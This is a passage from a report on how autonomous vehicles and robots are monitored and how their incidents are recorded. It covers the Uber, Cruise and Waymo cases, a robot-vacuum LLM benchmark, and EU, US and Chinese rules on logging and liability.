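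The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had the means to check whether operators were paying attention, but seldom used them. The car relied on the operator in an emergency, but no monitor raised an alarm when she looked away. Uber later installed cameras that sound a chime if the operator looks away for several seconds.

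The investigators could also check some of Uber's data against the Volvo's control modules, which had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. The two sources agreed on the car's movements. The investigators had no second source for the classifications and predicted paths, which they studied through a playback that Uber supplied.

### An impact recorded on the wrong side

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) published an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms, so this account is less independent than the NTSB's. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from outside the company, but relied mainly on the same two reports.

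A human driver in a Nissan hit the woman first and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, and braking any later than that could not have prevented contact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car's response after the impact made her injuries worse. It went wrong in four steps:

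1. The collision detector correctly registered an impact and used tracking data from just before it to work out where on the car it had occurred. The laser sensors that supplied this data had a view only of the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The detector therefore recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
2. The software treated a side impact as less severe, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
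3. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept this as a place to stop.
4. After a pause of less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 6 metres.

The collision detector would usually be scored as a success, because it raised an alarm when there was a collision. The harm came from the fallback that followed. Most laboratory tests of monitors do not measure what happens after the alarm, so they would miss this kind of error. The care-home robot could make a similar mistake if it pulled its arm back after every unexpected contact, even when a resident's sleeve was caught in the gripper.

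The car had other evidence that something was wrong. Its anti-lock brakes activated as a front wheel ran over the woman, and its traction control activated 3.8 seconds after impact because her body was resisting the car's movement. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

The car finally stopped because of a monitor designed to detect mechanical faults. By 5.8 seconds after impact, the left rear wheel had turned by a noticeably different amount from the others, so the software stopped the car immediately. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly said it was good the car had stopped there, because it could otherwise have driven up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over, according to Quinn Emanuel.

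A rule that kept the car still after any collision with a possible pedestrian would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave some cars blocking traffic after minor scrapes. It is hard to estimate how many from the published analysis, because much of the detail about how the detector grades collisions is redacted.

### A video meant to speak for itself

Cruise had good evidence of the dragging within hours, but its staff didn't tell the regulators about it clearly. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the night and the following day from more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors:

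- Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging.
- At 2:14 a.m., a full 45-second video became available. The system did not notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data, and a link reached staff only at 6:28 a.m.
- At 3:45 a.m., an engineer worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 members.
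- At 6:00 a.m., more than 100 people attended a meeting that discussed the dragging.
- At 10:30 a.m., Cruise staff met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.
- At 1:40 p.m., Cruise sent NHTSA the full video. About an hour later, it filed a written crash report that left out the dragging.

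Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. They expected NHTSA to ask why the car had moved and had prepared an answer. The ten-day report also omitted the dragging, after a paralegal had checked for updates and found none. Cruise included it only in the 30-day report. Its communications team kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately, even after senior staff had learned otherwise.

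California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of withholding the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm did not interview the regulators, so this conclusion rests mostly on Cruise's documents and what Cruise's employees remembered.

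Hash chains and signatures would not have helped here, because nobody had altered the log. Automatically sending the regulator the complete video after a serious crash would have been more useful. Even then, somebody would have had to point out the dragging, which appeared in only one of nine camera views.

Cruise also had much better records of its car than of its own disclosures. A forensic review could not establish which video the company had shown the DMV. A database recorded which employees had opened the file on the crash, but not whether they had looked at its photographs, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path. According to an internal interviewer's notes, two remote operators recalled that the car had moved after the impact, but there is no sign that Cruise asked them until more than a week after the crash.

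### Every car asking at once

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes each involved a single robot, but a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025 disrupted a whole fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

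Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) says that people called "fleet response" agents answer queries from the software. Waymo doesn't say how many requests they received or how long the delays were. Older figures from Cruise suggest that such a team may have little spare capacity. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reported that Cruise had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 cars, and that each car was in a remote session 2% to 4% of the time. On those figures, an average agent would be busy between 30% and 80% of the time on an ordinary day.

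Suppose one agent looks after 20 cars at the upper end of that range, and a power cut makes each car send help requests three times as often per minute of driving. If cars have to stop until the agent responds, only about 8 of the 20 can be moving at any given moment. A queue would remain until requests became less frequent or more agents came on duty.

Engineers who calibrate a monitor for one robot at a time can easily overlook the risk that many robots will raise alarms together. Staff can probably handle a couple of dozen false alarms spread over a day, but a shared cause, such as a power cut or a faulty software update, can put every robot in unfamiliar conditions at once. The conformal guarantee then no longer applies to any of them, and the alarms may all arrive within minutes.

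Stopping can be a poor fallback for a fleet even if it is reasonable for one car. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately. Two robots in a care home's kitchen doorway could get stuck the same way.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems right for the individual cars, which asked for help when they were uncertain, as their designers intended. But the company had not prepared for thousands of uncertain situations in one day. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need for rules on how robotaxi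 companies use remote assistance.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It eventually paused its service in the area, told cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It is also giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

Reducing the number of requests should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check. Whether this is safe depends on how often the agent's answer differed from what the car would have done alone. If agents approved 999 of every 1,000 requests without changes, most of the requests were probably unnecessary, but if they stopped the car in 50 of every 1,000, Waymo would be removing a useful monitor. Waymo's account of the power cut does not include how often the answers differed.

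### Trouble visible only in the text

Some unintended behaviour does not show in a robot's movements. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in practical jobs, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office for its 2025 benchmark *Butter-Bench*. The main job was to fetch and deliver butter, which included finding the right package and noticing that the recipient had moved. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot.

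In one run, a robot vacuum cleaner was low on battery and repeatedly failed to dock with its charger. Its language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, began to output pages of melodramatic text about the failure, including mock diagnoses of its own condition. Someone watching the robot in the office would have noticed only that it wasn't charging.

A novelty detector on the camera would probably have missed this, since a charging dock is a familiar sight. Comparing action chunks doesn't apply to a planner that sends simple commands to other software. A progress monitor or a plain time limit would have caught the failed docking, but only a monitor that reads the planner's output could catch the change in the text. Even a crude check could work, such as an alarm when the text for one step is ten times its usual length or the planner repeats the same command many times.

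Guardrails such as *RoboSafe* ignore the planner's reasoning, but engineers could still send that reasoning to a separate monitor that cannot approve steps. The "reason" field in Winfield's draft standard could preserve some of it for an investigator.

It is less clear what the robot should do after such an alarm. The practical problem was that the robot was about to run out of power, so calling a person would have been a sensible response. The text isn't evidence that the model was suffering, and strange text doesn't necessarily lead to dangerous movement. Engineers can't set an alarm threshold from one transcript, because they would need to know how often odd text precedes a physical failure and how often it appears during successful runs.

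### Counts without denominators

Laboratory papers usually report how many successful rollouts there were and how many of them a monitor interrupted, so readers can calculate its false-alarm rate. Company accounts of these incidents seldom include enough data to do this. Waymo gives the number of dark signals its cars crossed but not the number of requests they made. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking but gave no rate from before or after the change.

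The Cruise figures from CNBC show about one remote-assistance session for every four to five miles, but they don't give a false-alarm rate. Cruise said that its cars often requested help before it was certain they would need it, so a session might end without the person doing anything. Counting every such session as a false alarm would make the monitor look worse than it was, and counting every session as a failure would do the same to the car.

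Cruise described the October 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and Vogt reportedly called it an "edge case" when engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road. One event in five million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between one in about 200 million miles and one in about 900,000, so the company's record was too short to show that such injuries were extremely rare.

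Raw counts can also mislead about who caused an incident. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions, but so can an inattentive driver behind. The list doesn't separate the two causes or include the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

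Incident registries inherit these problems and add reporting bias. NHTSA's registry covers crashes that caused injury or property damage if a self-driving system was active within 30 seconds of the crash, so it excludes a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour without touching anything. In October 2023, NHTSA cited four incidents when it opened an investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians. Quinn Emanuel notes that Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. Incidents on busy streets, where people have phones out, are therefore more likely to come to light than similar ones in a private home.

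A registry entry can also be incomplete. Cruise's first two written reports on the October crash omitted the further harm caused by the car's fallback, so anyone relying on them would have classified the crash as a simple collision. Researchers who use such registries to decide which failures a monitor should catch would have missed the fallback failure, which was the most important one.

Surgical robots have a longer record, although surgeons control them directly and they don't run learned policies. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. About 8.6% described instruments operating in unintended ways. The paper estimated an average of about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures. This rate covers only reported harm. Hospitals and manufacturers don't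 report every event, and a report doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm.

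## Which records the law requires and who may read them

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require companies that sell robots in the European Union to build certain logs into them. This is the closest European law comes to requiring a black box for robots, but the regulation gives only inspectors access to the logs, not people a robot might hurt.

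### Logs for an inspector

The Machinery Regulation contains three recording duties:

- Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy must record data on how their software-based safety systems make decisions. They must retain each piece of data for one year.
- Machines must log interventions and every version of their safety software uploaded after sale. This log must cover the five years after each upload.
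- Machines must collect evidence of any change to their software or its configuration, whether or not somebody authorised it. This duty has no stated retention period.

A safety system is one that serves to reduce a risk. In the care-home robot, software that detects a hand near the gripper and slows the arm would count. The policy that chooses which plate to lift probably wouldn't, so the one-year log could show whether the robot detected the resident's hand but not why the arm was reaching across her.

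The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Its list of safety components links the term to machine learning, which suggests a broad meaning, but a manufacturer could argue that a policy stops evolving once it leaves the factory. The regulation also sets no sampling rate or format, so a company could follow Winfield's draft standard for the ethical black box or use a format that only its own engineers can read.

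The one-year and five-year logs are kept "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The duty to keep them does not give the owner, an injured person or an independent investigator a right to read them. It also might not cover robots in private homes, because the regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. It is unclear whether a humanoid robot that washes dishes is a household appliance.

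### The AI Act at one remove

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires systems it classes as high-risk to automatically log events throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, sets a different period.

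The provider must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

These duties won't apply directly to the care-home robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products that must follow the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules.

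The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, including the provider's duties to log events, keep the logs and report incidents. The list omits Article 26, which requires the organisation using the system to keep its logs. Unless the Commission fills this gap, a care home could wipe a robot's local memory after an accident without breaking the new requirements, though national rules on evidence might still forbid it.

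Surgical robots remain directly under the AI Act, and its high-risk rules apply to them from 2 August 2028. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a list of sensitive uses that includes emotion recognition. If the care-home robot also judged residents' moods from their faces, that function would need AI Act logs from the earlier date.

Models already on sale when the AI Act's rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a surgical robot launched in July 2028 could remain on sale for years without the required logs.

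### What a missing log costs in court

The new Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep records. *Physical AI*, an overview by the law firm CMS, explains that the directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

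An injured person must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the robot was defective in either of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble includes products that lack the logging functions the law requires.

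A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, and a complete log may be its best way to do so.

Suppose a claim is worth €40,000, and a missing log raises the claimant's chance of winning from 30% to 70%. The missing log costs the manufacturer an average of €16,000 per claim. If one robot in 1,000 leads to such a claim, the average cost is €16 per robot, which would cover a memory card but not much engineering.

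A log can also prove the claimant's case, so a manufacturer that expects its logs to be damaging has a reason to record as little as the law permits. Because the disclosure duty covers only evidence the manufacturer has, it is weakest where no law required a log.

Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires safety-decision data to be kept for only one year. If an injured person waits 18 months to sue, the manufacturer may already have lawfully deleted the data.

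The courts have not yet settled how the directive fits with the word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation, because both laws are too new. A manufacturer might argue that the word reserves the logs for inspectors. A court could reply that it limits the purpose of the logging duty, not the court's power to order disclosure.

### The care home's data and the resident's

The EU's Data Act gives the user of a connected product access to its data without a lawsuit. CMS's *Data Act and Physical AI* explains that the user is whoever owns, rents or leases the robot, here the care home. The home can request, free of charge, any data the manufacturer has readily available and have it sent to a third party, such as an independent investigator. Models put on sale after 12 September 2026 must have this access built in.

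The law covers raw readings such as position, speed and force. CMS interprets the European Commission's position as excluding most audiovisual material, and notes that the law doesn't require anyone to store data that the robot discards immediately. Manufacturers can also withhold trade secrets in narrow circumstances. The Commission has published guidance on vehicle data but none for robots, so it is unclear whether the law covers a planner's commands or a policy's action chunks.

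The resident isn't the user, even if the robot injured her. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, she can request a copy of her personal data. This should include video in which she is recognisable, though the care home may have to blur other people to protect their rights. She has no similar right to the arm's force readings unless they count as data about her.

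### Seconds before a crash

Rules for road vehicles specify much more precisely what starts a recording and how long it must be. A US event data recorder (EDR) saves data if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar device fires. It stores data such as speed and braking, but not what automated-driving software detected.

Recorders have had to cover the 5 seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. A December 2024 rule raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second. Manufacturers objected that the change would be difficult to engineer. *The On-Ramp*, a newsletter from the law firm Venable, reports that a new rule in May 2026 delayed it. The longer recording must be in 25% of the affected vehicles from 1 September 2028 and in all of them by 1 September 2031, with extra time for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders*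 (2026) cites production cycles and technical feasibility as the reasons for the delay.

UN Regulation 160 covers ordinary crash recorders, while Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane and the recorders they must carry. A Regulation 157 recorder is mainly used to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. It logs a time-stamped entry when, for example, the system switches on, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre.

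China's 2021 rules for road tests require much more, including video and what the car's sensors detected. China's mandatory standard for recorders in production cars with automated driving, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026.

| Rule | What triggers storage | What the recorder stores |
|---|---|---|
| US EDR, original requirement | Speed change of 8 km/h within 150 ms, or an airbag | 5 s before the crash |
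| US EDR, phased in 2028–2031 | Same | 20 s before the crash |
| UN Regulation 160 | Same, or a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet | 5 s before the crash |
| UN Regulation 157 | Change of control, emergency manoeuvre, collision or serious fault | One time-stamped entry per event |
| China, road tests | Accident or system failure | At least 90 s before the event |

Crash triggers limit the data recorded, but they can miss collisions with the most vulnerable people. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 40 mph, the collision changes the car's speed by only about 70/2,070 × 40 = 1.4 mph, far below the US threshold of 5 mph (8 km/h). A robot arm that hits a resident may also slow very little. An EDR also stops recording soon after impact, so it would have missed the dragging in San Francisco several seconds later.

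US law is clearer than EU law about who owns the recorded data. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in a vehicle's event data recorder (EDR) belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people generally need that person's consent or a court order to access them, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations and emergency medical care.

Separately, the 2025 version of NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report the most serious self-driving crashes within five days, including any that kill someone or involve a collision with a pedestrian. The order doesn't specify what the car must record, and Cruise's first reports showed that a company can file on time and still omit the most serious part of a crash. According to Venable, California has also stopped requiring reports on how often drivers took over from the software and has set new data requirements instead.

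### A standard that wants both tracing and deletion

China's industry ministry announced a plan on 2 December 2026 for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times reports that the standard would cover accountability and require a unique, tamper-proof identifier for each robot, informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data. Companies would have to delete data within set time limits and irreversibly erase everything on a robot when they scrap it.

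The plan is one of nine for mandatory humanoid standards, all open for public comment from 3 to 9 December. Each standard has 18 months for development, according to the Russian news report *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (72news.ru, 2026), so none is likely to be ready before mid-2028. China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026.

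A tamper-proof identifier shows which robot was present but doesn't record what it did. *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (Beijing government, 2026) describes a platform that already gives humanoids an identity that follows them from development to recycling. This should help investigators trace a faulty batch of grippers. To reconstruct one accident, they would also need the robot's log, which might already have been deleted under the deletion rules.

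New guidelines for developers from China's science ministry, covered in Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, call for both traceability and collecting no more personal data than necessary. These requirements are in tension because how much data is necessary depends on whether the purpose is to clear a table or to explain a future accident.

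The case for deleting recordings is strong in a home. A robot's cameras may record people undressing, taking medicine or arguing with their families, and visitors may never have agreed to be filmed. Thieves could steal the recordings, and a care home could use them to monitor its staff. Nearly all of the footage shows ordinary days and will never help to explain an accident.

The people who most need privacy may also most need the record. A resident with dementia may be unable to describe how she got a bruise, and her family may notice it only a week later. If the footage is gone, the family has to rely on the accounts of the company and the care home, either of which may be at fault. A strict deletion rule can therefore help a company avoid responsibility for harming its customers while appearing to protect their privacy.

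Some measures would ease the conflict. The robot could keep joint and force readings for months but overwrite images after a few days, unless somebody asks to preserve them. The resident and her family should be able to make that request, since the care home may prefer to let the images be overwritten. The recorder could also encrypt the images so that opening them requires two keys, one held by the resident's representative and one by an outside investigator.

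### Insurers, auditors and inspectors

Companies could also install recorders without a law. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes a proposal published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by researchers, developers, insurers and officials. The proposal calls for a risk assessment before a system goes into use, an audit trail that includes a black box, and adherence to local and national regulations. The recorders would go into all kinds of autonomous systems, including robot lawnmowers.

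The group expected insurers, courts and customers to push companies into keeping records, since insurers want to know the risks they cover and courts need evidence to assign liability. It didn't call for government mandates. One member worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re.

This could work for a chain of care homes, which needs liability insurance anyway and could get a lower premium for robots with good recorders. It is less likely to work for private buyers, who seldom take out a separate policy for a robot lawnmower. An insurer would also want the data for its own purposes, including finding grounds to refuse a claim.

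Legal requirements are slow to take effect. US cars won't all have the 20-second recording until almost seven years after the original rule, and the EU has postponed its AI logging duties. An insurer can act faster, by changing its terms at the next renewal. But a law can give an injured resident access to the records and penalise a company that refuses, while an insurance contract gives her no rights if she isn't a party to it.

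The group also wanted companies to publish their black-box data and interviews after accidents, so that outside analysts could suggest improvements for other manufacturers. This makes sense for a crash on a public road, but after an accident in a bedroom the company would have to remove so much private detail that the published record might be of little use.

Whoever demands the records, somebody has to check that they are valid. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint without peer review, specifies an independent monitor for this job. It sets out eleven requirements, each based on a legal duty or a physical limit, with a test that an outsider can carry out. It derives three limits mathematically:

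- The monitor responds too slowly to take part in the robot's immediate reactions, so it can provide evidence but not emergency braking.
- Calibration determines the smallest deviation that the monitor can detect, and averaging doesn't help. If a force sensor reads 5 newtons too low, the average of 1,000 readings will still be about 5 newtons too low.
- A monitor that learns what is normal while the robot is starting up can silently disable one of its own checks. The record will then look as if the robot passed.

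The last limit matters most to an inspector, because a log with no alarms could mean that nothing went wrong or that the check wasn't working. The preprint includes no empirical validation, so we don't know how often the check fails this way on real robots.

### A scald at lunch

Suppose the care-home robot went on sale in spring 2027. At lunch, its arm knocks over a cup of hot tea, which scalds a resident. The table shows which records EU law would require to be kept, on the most likely reading of rules that no court has yet interpreted.

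| Data | Must anybody keep it? | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand detector's decisions | Yes, for one year, if the detector counts as self-evolving | National authority; probably the resident, through a court |
| Safety-software versions | Yes, for five years | Same |
| Joint angles and forces | No | If stored, the care home and anyone it chooses; the resident, through a court |
| Camera images | No | If stored, the resident, for images of herself; more through a court |
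| Planner's commands and action chunks | Probably not | If stored, the resident, through a court; possibly the care home |
| Monitor's scores and alarms | Only if the monitor is a safety system | Same as for the hand detector or the planner, depending on its status |

An inspector could therefore learn whether the robot had detected the resident's hand, but might not be able to find out why the arm moved towards the cup. The law doesn't clearly require the manufacturer to keep the data needed to rerun the policy, including its camera images and random numbers. If the manufacturer kept this data anyway, the resident would have to sue to see most of it. The requirements due in August 2028 may expand what must be logged, depending on how the Commission words them.

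The case of the half-full plate would produce even fewer records. The robot injured nobody, so there is no serious incident to report and no damage to support a liability claim. The hand detector worked normally, and its log would not show whether the resident had finished eating. She could ask the care home for the video of herself at lunch, if the robot stored it and hasn't yet recorded over it.
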